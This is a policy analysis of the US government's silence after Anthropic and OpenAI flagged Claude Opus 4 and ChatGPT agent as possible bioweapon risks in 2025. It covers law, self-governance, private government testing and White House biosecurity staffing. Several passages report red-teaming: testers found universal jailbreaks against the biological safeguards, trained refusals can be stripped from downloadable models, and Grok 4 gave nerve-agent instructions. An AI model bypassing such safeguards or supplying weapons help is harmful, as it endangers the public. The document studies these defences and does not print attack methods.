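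Adler was less worried about Opus 4 itself than about the models that would follow it. He thought Anthropic had no secret technique, so other developers would probably match Opus 4 within months, and no federal or state law required them to test as carefully or add similar safeguards. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after OpenAI previewed it. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it without the developer's supervision. Anthropic had tested that model and found few if any guardrails against requests about biological weapons, although it was not yet very capable in that field.

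Anthropic's classifiers protect only its own model, and it has no power to make a competitor with an equally capable model adopt them. This is a serious problem for the argument that the companies had already dealt with the danger. Only a government could have required American developers to use such classifiers or negotiated about foreign developers.

Events have partly supported Adler's view. OpenAI made its own designation eight weeks after Anthropic's, though OpenAI was one of the more careful developers and also added safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside data indicating that models anyone can download are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held for biology, which the data do not establish, a downloadable equivalent of Opus 4 would have arrived between late September 2025 and late January 2026. The institute noted that users can cheaply remove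 the trained refusals from such models, and that developers cannot fix a weakness in copies already on other people's computers.

The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first sign of a capability and its wide availability to attackers. During that time a government can tighten rules and strengthen other defences. When a company makes a designation because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the buffer is roughly at its start, and a government that waits for proof loses some of that time.

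The safeguards on the two products were also open to question. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's favourable commentary, Teran still asked how well OpenAI's system would resist jailbreaks and how quickly the company could detect and stop an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute later reported that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But the best defences had improved greatly. The time an expert needed to break the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

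Adler's argument has weak points, some of which he acknowledged. Anthropic might have been wrong about the risk, few people want to kill with biological weapons, and getting the materials might be harder than he supposed. He also had a professional stake in the tests that he wanted governments to act on. The later laboratory trial gives his critics some support, since most novices failed with or without AI.

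His argument is also mainly about action, and a government can act without commenting. Even the British testers had mostly shared their results inside government and with the companies until December 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But when a government acts privately, other developers do not learn what it expects of them, and DNA suppliers and local health authorities get no reason to prepare. Even a public statement that the question was open would have had some value for them.

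### How much the weak evidence explains

The state of the evidence is a good explanation for why the government raised no alarm. In the summer of 2025, the published results did not support telling the public that either model would enable a novice to build a weapon. A warning from the Department of Homeland Security would have claimed more than the developers did, and the laboratory trial might later have made it look rash.

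Uncertainty about the evidence explains much less well why the government did not comment at all. An agency can publish results with their limitations, as the US AI Safety Institute did in 2024. In 2025 CAISI could have written that Opus 4 had come near one of Anthropic's thresholds and exceeded another, and that nobody yet knew what this meant in a laboratory.

If officials had been responding to the strength of the evidence, one might also expect them to have treated the two designations differently. The case for concern was stronger for Opus 4, which raised novices' scores by a factor of 2.5 in one trial, while the nearest equivalent trial of ChatGPT agent showed little change. The known public response was the same for both, though perhaps both fell short of some standard officials had in mind.

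Weak evidence would explain the government's silence only if an official had read the results in 2025 and judged them too weak to discuss. Someone may have done so, but no public statement from that year records such a judgement.

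## Silence as acceptance of the companies' self-governance

On this explanation, the government said nothing because officials were content to let Anthropic and OpenAI judge the test results, and the companies had already done what the government would have wanted. Officials were free to take that view because the law gave them nothing to enforce in mid-2025.

### What the law required

Thirteen days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the Congressional Research Service reported in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Congress had passed no law giving agencies broad authority over the development or use of AI. Colorado Legislative Council Staff described the same gap the following January in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress had passed some narrower AI provisions, but no known federal statute required developers to report a designation or agencies to answer one.

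Something close to a reporting duty existed until January 2025. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's first example was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI later used very similar wording for the thresholds that they could not rule out their models had reached. Safeguards did not take a model outside the definition, so the ASL-3 protections would not have exempted Opus 4.

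Developers had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST issued guidance on these tests, the reports had to include any results on whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published much of this kind of information in 2025.

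Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biden gave no reason for the difference, but presumably a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

The lower limit would not have covered Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent because they are general-purpose language models. It is unclear whether either exceeded the higher limit, which the Commerce Department wrote in September 2024 was above "all or virtually all models in use". So even if Biden's order had stayed in force, one or both companies might have had nothing to report. A designation alone would not have triggered the duty to report.

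The department sought the information under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand records from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. It sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would report any large training run planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions, including any about red-team results. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies at first, and it left the biological models above the lower limit to a separate survey.

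Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, four months before Anthropic's designation. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), where he gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the old order (Fortune, 2025). In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), the White House criticized "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies.

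The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect test results and removed the basis for the proposed quarterly reports. It also ended the Energy Department's instruction to build tools for judging whether AI models could produce biological or chemical threats. But the Defense Production Act is a statute, so it remained in force, and Trump's list of revoked orders did not include the 2012 order that lets the Commerce Department use the act's powers. The department could therefore probably still have demanded the evidence behind either designation, if it could justify the request as an assessment of the defence industry.

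Biden's order required companies to inform the government but did not require the government to reply, so its revocation explains less of the silence than it may seem to. The reports would also have been confidential, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. An agency that knew about a dangerous capability only from these reports could hardly have discussed it in public. The revocation mainly ended a routine that might have brought the test results to an official's attention.

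### The case for leaving the decision to the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had no federal duty to act, but they tested their models for biological risk, restricted their products at some cost to themselves, and told the public more than a confidential report would have. A regulator with the same evidence might have ordered nothing further, and would probably have known less about the models and moved more slowly. Officials who saw it this way had little reason to comment. They also had a reason to stay silent, because a federal statement that alarmed customers might have discouraged the next developer from making such a designation.

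Self-governance also seemed to be spreading. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Anthropic later reported that the ASL-3 protections had proved feasible with a reasonable burden on its operations, and that some other companies had introduced similar filters against bioweapons requests.

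There is some evidence that federal officials trusted the companies. On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop systems that carry out multi-step tasks for the department. CDAO wrote that such companies "pioneer efforts to address both the potential benefits and risks" of the most advanced AI, which is among the closest that federal statements from 2025 came to praising the developers' work on safety.

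Anthropic had other federal customers too. In October its chief executive wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that the company was offering Claude across the federal government for $1, and that Claude was running on classified networks and at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Officials would hardly have allowed this if they had thought Anthropic careless about security.

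But the contracts are weak evidence of what anyone thought of the designations. The announcement came three days before OpenAI's designation, so it cannot have been a response to it. Anthropic had made its designation almost eight weeks earlier, but the contracts, like the White House's approval of the Claude app, concerned the government's own use of AI. CDAO also gave the same contract ceiling and praise to xAI, which had released a new model the week before without publishing any safety information.

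### Grok 4

That model was Grok 4. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a newsletter issue published the day after OpenAI's designation, reported that safety testers soon found the model would give detailed instructions for making the nerve agents tabun and VX. Both are chemical weapons, so this finding does not establish what the model could do in biology. It also does not establish that a novice could have followed the instructions.

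Safety researchers at rival companies objected to xAI's handling of safety. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called it "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, though it had not published the results. So xAI may have governed itself to some extent, but nobody outside the company could check.

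An official who trusted the companies' precautions and one who paid them no attention would both have kept quiet about Opus 4, but they should have reacted differently to Grok 4. An official who relied on developers to find and manage the danger should have been most worried about xAI, which gave no public sign of having done so. Even a mild remark that xAI ought to publish its results would have suggested that officials were silent about Opus 4 because they were satisfied with Anthropic's precautions.

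No such remark from a federal official is known. However, the search for federal statements did not cover reactions to Grok 4, so there may have been one. Someone may also have complained to xAI privately. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against the explanation.

CDAO had presumably chosen the four companies before Grok 4 came out, so the Pentagon's award to xAI was not a verdict on the release. CDAO could still have postponed the announcement, or avoided describing all four as pioneers in dealing with risk. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) called xAI's inclusion perhaps more surprising than the others', because its Grok chatbot had recently made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology. If that scandal did not keep xAI off the list, missing test results were unlikely to. The department was apparently not using these contracts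 to reward good conduct, so Anthropic's own contract is weak evidence of approval.

Even so, the White House was evidently willing to set conditions on how companies built their models, at least when the government was the customer. Transformer noted in the same issue that the White House was reportedly preparing an order to make federal AI contractors supply politically neutral models. The White House could have used the same method to ask contractors for biological test results.

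### Sacks's attack on Anthropic

White House adviser David Sacks claimed in October 2025 that Anthropic was fear-mongering. If he believed this, he probably wasn't content to rely on the company's judgement about its own models. But the dispute was mostly about who should make the rules for AI, and Sacks's position on that question fits self-governance fairly well.

Earlier in the year the administration had backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Anthropic then supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, something federal law did not require. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt. No other major AI lab backed SB 53, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

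Sacks argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Amodei replied that he also preferred a single federal standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that Anthropic had supported the exemption for smaller companies, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it wanted to crush start-ups. Jack Clark, whose essay had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

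Anthropic had published its safety policy voluntarily since 2023, and SB 53 made this mandatory. Someone who wanted developers to govern themselves might well have approved of the voluntary practice and opposed the law. In this respect, the dispute slightly supports the explanation.

The charge of fear-mongering counts against reading the silence as acceptance. Someone who thinks a company exaggerates danger to gain an advantage will discount its warnings and has no reason to be reassured by its safeguards. If officials already held this view in May, their silence would have meant disbelief. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that Sacks's frustration had been building for months, so it may have begun before the summer, but no known statement connects it to Opus 4. The distrust lasted, since Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still accusing Amodei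 of seeking regulatory capture in August 2026.

In his reply, Amodei listed the defence contract, the classified work, his company's praise for the AI Action Plan and a good conversation with Trump as evidence that Anthropic and the administration got on well. He did not claim that any official had approved of the protections on Opus 4. This is a small clue that no senior official had praised them, since he would probably have wanted to mention such praise unless it was confidential.

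### Approval and the mere absence of rules

A government may make no rules for an industry because it trusts the industry, because it thinks rules would be too burdensome, or because it has never considered the question. Only the first reason amounts to accepting self-governance. The White House's stated reason in January 2025 was the burden on companies, and it could have given that reason even if no developer had had a safety policy.

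If officials had considered what Anthropic did and approved of it, they would probably have left some trace. They would have known roughly what ASL-3 involved and had some opinion on whether it was enough, but no public record of such an opinion is known from 2025. CDAO's sentence about pioneers is too general to count as one, and it also covered xAI.

A weaker form of acceptance is harder to rule out. Officials may have seen the headlines, gathered that the companies had taken precautions, and moved on. This is quite plausible, particularly as none of them had a legal duty to look further, and it would have left no trace. But it would mean only that nobody felt an urgent need to act because of the companies' safeguards, not that anyone in government had decided the safeguards were good enough.

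### Anthropic's verdict in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and an account of what the earlier versions had achieved. Anthropic (2026) explained that when a model reached one of its capability thresholds, the company had planned to add safeguards and then use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. It had hoped governments would consider requiring such safeguards from all developers. If federal officials stayed silent because they were content with what Anthropic had done in May 2025, they missed much of the purpose of the thresholds.

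Anthropic concluded that this part of the plan had mostly failed. It wrote that government action on AI safety had been slow, that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", and that federal engagement was not arising "organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds". The company counted its activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 as a success but did not credit it with prompting any federal response. It did see its influence in the laws of California and New York and in European rules that require developers to publish safety frameworks.

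Anthropic blamed the lack of response partly on its own evidence. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not establish that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act. It also blamed political hostility to regulation. Neither reason suggests that Anthropic thought the government had examined its safeguards and found them sufficient.

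Anthropic had an interest in this account, because it cited others' failure to act as a reason for loosening its own promises. Its old policy implied that it would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable, and the new one dropped that. Anthropic argued that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund broadly accept this argument, but reply that a company that believes the argument should push harder for regulation.

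They also describe an incentive that makes self-governance a less reliable source of warnings. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. This problem may have been small in 2025 because Anthropic could afford the ASL-3 safeguards, but it expected those for higher levels to be much harder, and perhaps impossible for one company to provide. A government that waits for designations relies on companies to report against their own interests, and reporting becomes more burdensome for them as the models become more dangerous.

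The new policy would not have let down officials who trusted Anthropic on Opus 4. The company kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain at least that level against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew a promise about more powerful models, and it did not need any federal agency's permission to do so.

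## What the government was told and tested in private

Anthropic did not need federal permission to release Claude Opus 4, but some federal employees tested the model before its release. OpenAI also gave federal testers early access to ChatGPT agent. This early access supports a more charitable explanation of the government's silence, that agencies handled the designations privately and saw no reason to publish anything.

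Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the two companies, which had an interest in looking cooperative. The British institute has confirmed its part, and NIST confirmed in a September 2025 notice that CAISI worked with both firms. As far as is known, federal officials have not published their conclusions about biological risk from either model.

### Anthropic's warning in March 2025

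Anthropic warned the White House about biological capability eleven weeks before the first designation. OSTP had asked for advice on its planned AI Action Plan, and Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March that Claude Sonnet 3.7, its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in its own tests and said it had validated the finding in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

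If that is right, staff at the US AI Safety Institute knew by early March that Anthropic's models were getting better at this kind of work. The claim is hard to check because Anthropic's footnote for it leads to the company's June 2024 announcement of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic expected many more AI systems to raise national security questions in the coming years, and it asked the government to prepare. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and have NIST develop tests with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Homeland Security departments. The testers would need classified computers and colleagues who understood both AI and national security. Anthropic also proposed classified and unclassified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share information about threats, including malicious use of the companies' models. It thought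 the government should make developers test for critical security risks if there was evidence of them, but that officials first needed the means to produce and weigh that evidence.

Anthropic posted the submission on its website, but the warning about Sonnet 3.7 was easy to overlook. It takes up one paragraph in a document that also covers chip exports, electricity supply and federal purchases of AI, and it serves mainly to support the request for more testing. An official at OSTP could have read the whole submission and remembered it as a list of policy requests.

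Anthropic got some of what it had asked for. The administration kept the institute under a new name, and in the Action Plan the White House told it to lead evaluations for weapons risks. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic claims that many of the plan's recommendations reflect its March submission, although it still wanted transparency standards for developers. Anthropic had an obvious motive to claim influence, and other organisations were asking for similar things. But OSTP had at least heard about the trend, and the White House later ordered more testing. Anthropic had not asked the White House to comment on particular models.

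### The agreements behind the tests

The joint exercises grew out of agreements that the US AI Safety Institute announced on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum setting out how the institute would get access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

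NIST linked the agreements to President Biden's executive order on AI, but because the testing had always been voluntary, it was able to continue after Trump revoked that order. But a company can also withhold a model from voluntary testing whenever it likes. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* later reported that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.1.

NIST did not promise in its announcement to publish any results. The institutes' two reports in late 2024 therefore went beyond the announced terms, and CAISI did not break those terms if it published nothing in 2025.

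Testers also had a way to reach the departments that know most about weapons. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up an interagency taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Through TRAINS, a tester who found something worrying in Opus 4 could have told a weapons scientist at a national laboratory without any public announcement. It is not publicly known whether the taskforce was still meeting in mid-2025 or discussed either model.

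### Federal tests of Claude Opus 4

The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, and UK AISI both tested Opus 4 before its release. In the model's system card, Anthropic described the tests as independent assessments of catastrophic risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not run its own chemical-weapons tests, so it relied partly on the two institutes' analysis for that risk.

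The federal testers also had access to unpublished material. Anthropic said it shared its complete assessment, including results it considered too sensitive to publish, with its pre-release testing partners. It also said both institutes would receive a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report. Anthropic's policy gives selected employees a version with the same light redaction.

A small office in the Commerce Department could therefore have known more about the model's biological abilities than any outside critic. That makes the argument about weak evidence more plausible, because someone in government had very probably seen the results. How the testers interpreted them is still unknown.

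The institute may even have contributed to the designation. Anthropic had committed in its policy to consider outside evaluators' findings when they were available, so if the federal assessment was ready in time, the company weighed it, among other things, when deciding that it could not rule out the danger. Institute staff who had helped the company reach that decision might not have thought they needed to respond to it.

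Both institutes also tested the classifiers that Anthropic switched on for Opus 4. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reported that each had evaluated several versions before the release of models such as Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The company gave the testers models with no safeguards, descriptions of how its safeguards worked, and the detailed rules for what the classifiers should block. It was in daily contact with them at critical times.

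The government testers found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after. One was a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic redesigned the underlying safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw. But Anthropic did not separate the American findings from the British ones, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this was CAISI's work. It also did not say which weaknesses it had fixed by 22 May.

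### Whether Anthropic gave the notice it had promised

Anthropic's policy promised to notify a US government entity, and although the promise did not clearly cover a precautionary designation, two details suggest that it was meant to. The policy's glossary defines the ASL-3 Standard as safeguards that Anthropic requires when it cannot certify a model as suitable for ASL-2, as was the case with Opus 4. The system card's chapter on dangerous capabilities also lists ASL-3 as the standard "required" for the model, although Anthropic stressed elsewhere in the card that the designation was provisional.

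No formal notice is publicly known. The closest equivalent is the capabilities report that Anthropic planned to send to the federal institute. Since the institute was part of the Commerce Department and had already tested the model, Anthropic could reasonably have considered the promise kept.

The promise was easy to keep because Anthropic did not specify which agency it would notify, how soon, or how much it would disclose. A short email to the testers might have been enough. The promise also did not oblige anyone to reply or pass the message on. The White House may have received a full account of the results from the Commerce Department or learned of the designation from the news.

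### What each institute did on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI early access to prototypes so they could try to defeat its biological safeguards, using questions OpenAI supplied. It later published detailed results from this work, but the biological findings it described came from UK AISI.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before the agent's release. OpenAI reported in the agent's system card that the testers did four rounds of attack and repair. The testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.

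OpenAI gave the British testers help that a criminal would lack. Its fuller account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025), says the testers received models with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor users' conversations. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August, and OpenAI dealt with more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

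According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated methods to find a universal attack, and they set off many automated warnings while looking for one. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker doing this and closed the account.

CAISI's published findings concern computer security. Its team studied an early version of ChatGPT agent, then attacked the released product and found two vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The flaws put the agent's users at risk but were unrelated to whether a novice could learn to make a pathogen.

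OpenAI said that CAISI had been evaluating its models' chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but gave no results for ChatGPT agent or any other model. CAISI may therefore have examined the agent's biological capabilities and kept its conclusions private. It may also have left the biological safeguards mostly to UK AISI, whose team included biosecurity specialists. OpenAI described the CAISI team as experts in cybersecurity and AI agents.

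If CAISI did leave the tests of OpenAI's bioweapons safeguards to UK AISI, the British government knew more about those safeguards than any other government. CAISI could have learned the results from UK AISI, since the two institutes had planned to work closely together. But the British testing would count as a federal response, even a private one, only if a US official received the findings and acted on them.

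### OpenAI's meetings with officials

A month before OpenAI designated such a model, it told the public to expect one. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, also announced a biodefense summit for July. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the guests would include government researchers and certain non-profits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios that the company wanted to do more with the national laboratories and the government generally.

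The summit took place as planned. NTI, the non-profit that praised OpenAI's precaution, described it as a meeting about how OpenAI's models could help with biodefense, with some discussion of reducing the risks of misuse. That makes it sound more like a research workshop than a warning to the government. The guests also may not have known about the designation, since it is unclear whether they met before or after 17 July.

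OpenAI also briefed officials privately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These briefings are better evidence than the summit that the company's concerns reached people with some authority. Little of what OpenAI told them is public, and the details matter. An official who heard that a model might help novices build weapons, but that OpenAI had blocked the dangerous answers, could have been reassured or alarmed.

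### The case for secrecy

There were sound reasons to keep much of this private. An attacker could learn what to ask Opus 4 from a detailed report on how it helped with a weapon. OpenAI kept its full safeguards report internal partly for this reason, and Anthropic treated even its list of worrying capabilities as sensitive, though it planned to share it with government institutes. Describing a weakness in a classifier before the developer has fixed it is also dangerous.

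Government experts may know from intelligence or past weapons programmes which steps in making a biological weapon most people fail at, and publicly confirming that a model had got such a step right would reveal that knowledge. This caution can extend to what the government tells the developer. Since February 2024, Anthropic has had a formal partnership on nuclear risk with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. NNSA gives the company only general measurements and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results of NNSA's tests.

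Under that partnership, NNSA's specialists had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, but the public first learned of it in November, from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A similar arrangement for biology could have existed in the summer of 2025 without any public sign of it at the time.

Commercial confidentiality was another reason the government did not respond publicly. Companies gave CAISI access voluntarily, and a developer that expects public criticism from its testers may show them less next time. That gives testers some reason to keep quiet about dangerous flaws they have already found, because they need access to find more.

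These are good reasons to withhold details but weaker reasons to withhold a conclusion. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had found seven universal attacks without explaining how to carry them out. The nuclear work also became public without its secrets being revealed. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic and the government's nuclear experts had built a tool to distinguish harmless questions about reactors from attempts to learn about weapons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* adds that the tool was already running on conversations with Claude and that the company would share its approach with other developers.

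Commercial confidence is probably the strongest argument for saying nothing at all, and it is most persuasive if CAISI disagreed with a developer, for example because it thought the safeguards too weak. Even one sentence from CAISI could then have embarrassed the company. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced that their models might be dangerous, so CAISI would hardly have embarrassed them by agreeing, or by confirming that it had tested the safeguards.

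### Testing a safeguard and deciding on policy

CAISI's testers could find out whether a classifier worked, but only the White House and the departments could decide whether other developers should have to install one, whether health authorities should prepare for more attacks, and whether to tell the public about any of it. There is no public evidence that the White House or the departments used the testers' results to make those decisions.

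UK AISI wrote in September 2025 that its work with developers had two purposes, to help governments better understand AI's risks and to help companies make their systems more secure. The American results that became public that month served the second purpose. The American work may have served the first just as well, but outsiders could tell only if officials had acted on what they learned.

The timing also makes the tests poor evidence that the government was responding to the designations. The agreements dated from August 2024, and UK AISI had started work on OpenAI's safeguards before the company announced ChatGPT agent. Federal testers would presumably have examined both models even if neither company had made a designation, because both were major releases by companies that had agreed to provide access. The designations may have led them to examine biological risks more closely, but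 the published accounts do not mention this.

A defender of the agencies could argue that results matter more than announcements, since government testers found real weaknesses, the companies fixed them, and a press release would not have stopped any attackers. This argument is strong for the two products. The testing is also evidence against the idea that the government had lost all interest in AI safety. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* noted that some of the work was continuing even though Vice President JD Vance had played down AI safety abroad.

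But repairs to Claude and ChatGPT did nothing about models from other companies, which were Adler's main worry.

### What private handling should have left visible

If officials had concluded in 2025 that commercial AI was making biological weapons easier to build, they would have needed money, people and rules to respond, and the government can rarely arrange these without leaving public records. The absence of such records would not prove that officials ignored the private warnings, but it would make it less likely that the warnings had much effect.

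CAISI would probably have asked for a larger budget and hired biologists or borrowed them from the national laboratories. OSTP and the National Security Council would have kept their biosecurity specialists to read the results. Other developers might have received guidance on when to test a model for biological risk and what protections to add. These signs would have taken different lengths of time to appear, because an agency can move staff within weeks but a new budget usually takes a year or more.

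The better safeguards are evidence that the testers did their job, and the Action Plan's order to CAISI is consistent with Anthropic's March warning having had some effect. Neither the safeguards nor the order shows whether a senior official considered the two designations and decided what to do about them.

Officials had a better opportunity to act through synthesis screening. An executive order from early May 2025, before either designation, had already called for a revised screening framework. Hopkins noted that it was due on 1 August, ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement and two weeks after OpenAI's. Officials who took the companies' warnings seriously could have used the revision to tighten the rules for DNA suppliers without a new law or project, and without mentioning Claude or ChatGPT. The government missed the deadline, which suggests that whatever officials heard in private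 that summer did not lead them to treat the work as urgent. Meeting it would have proved little about the effect of the warnings, because the deadline was set before the designations.

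## Lost staff, missed deadlines and the opportunity-first agenda

The White House had lost most of its biosecurity specialists by the time it missed the August 2025 deadline for new screening rules, which it did not publish until November 2026. This looks like neglect, but the reason for it is unclear. The White House may have had nobody left to respond to Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials may not have believed the companies' warnings, or they may have believed them but thought the growth of the AI industry mattered more.

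### The White House's biosecurity staff

The fullest account of the staffing is a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in August 2026. By the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biosecurity. They coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave senior officials scientific advice. After Trump returned to office, the team shrank quickly through cuts and reorganisations, and at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

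The White House relied instead on a small and changing group. One member, a junior fellow, had no security clearance and could not have read a classified assessment of Claude Opus 4 if one of the weapons laboratories had written one. The group also included a part-time worker from the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force doctor who had previously advised the White House's medical staff.

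Nearly all of this comes from four former officials who spoke anonymously, most of them for fear of professional retaliation. Three of the four had worked for both Biden and Trump, so partisanship is an unlikely motive, though they may still resent how they or their colleagues lost their jobs. No rival account is known. The article does not date the periods without a specialist, so they may not have coincided with either designation.

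Other reports give dates for some of the losses. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in 2022 after the mistakes of the Covid-19 pandemic, had 18 staff in January 2025. TIME reported that more than half of them were leaving as Biden's administration handed over to Trump's. Some of that was probably ordinary turnover under a new president, but the new administration did not replace the staff who left. In March, Goodman reported for CNN that the office was still unstaffed (*As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*). Think Global Health, an online magazine, reported that the last of the old staff had gone by the end of June, and accused the administration of ignoring its legal obligation to maintain the office.

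The National Security Council kept a specialist for longer. Gerald Parker had commanded the Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, and experts were relieved when his appointment was reported in February, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025). News outlets disagree about his job. NOTUS, a Washington news site, says he was appointed to head the pandemic office. Think Global Health says that appointment never went through and that he was the council's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. The members of his small team, left over from the Biden years, gradually departed, and he resigned in July. Two of the former officials said that the council's health security unit also closed.

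Parker apparently still worked at the White House on 22 May, when Anthropic announced its designation. He had run a leading biodefence laboratory, and his duties included biosecurity. He would have understood what it meant for a chatbot to help a novice obtain a pathogen, but it is unknown whether he read the announcement or advised anyone about it. A lack of expert staff therefore does not explain the government's silence on Anthropic's designation well. It explains the silence on OpenAI's better, depending on which day in July Parker left, and the silence that autumn better still.

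The staff shortage was also mainly in the White House. More than 50 government experts attended OpenAI's biodefence summit that July, according to the Inquirer, and CAISI was testing both companies' products. Those experts and CAISI's staff could have supplied the facts for a public answer. But somebody close to the president would normally have had to propose one, and the people most likely to do so were leaving.

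### The deadlines in Trump's May 2025 order

On 5 May 2025, 17 days before Anthropic released Opus 4, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave his administration a biosecurity timetable. The order does not mention AI. It deals mostly with what Trump called "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, and that could have serious consequences for society.

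Trump gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace a 2024 framework on synthesis screening, and 120 days to do the same for a 2024 policy on high-risk research. He also wanted a strategy within 180 days for research that receives no federal money. That strategy had to include synthesis screening. If the government lacked the legal powers to carry it out, OSTP was to help send him a proposal for new legislation by the same date.

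| Task | Due | What had appeared by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New framework for synthesis screening | Early August 2025 | A policy released on 5 November 2026, 15 months late |
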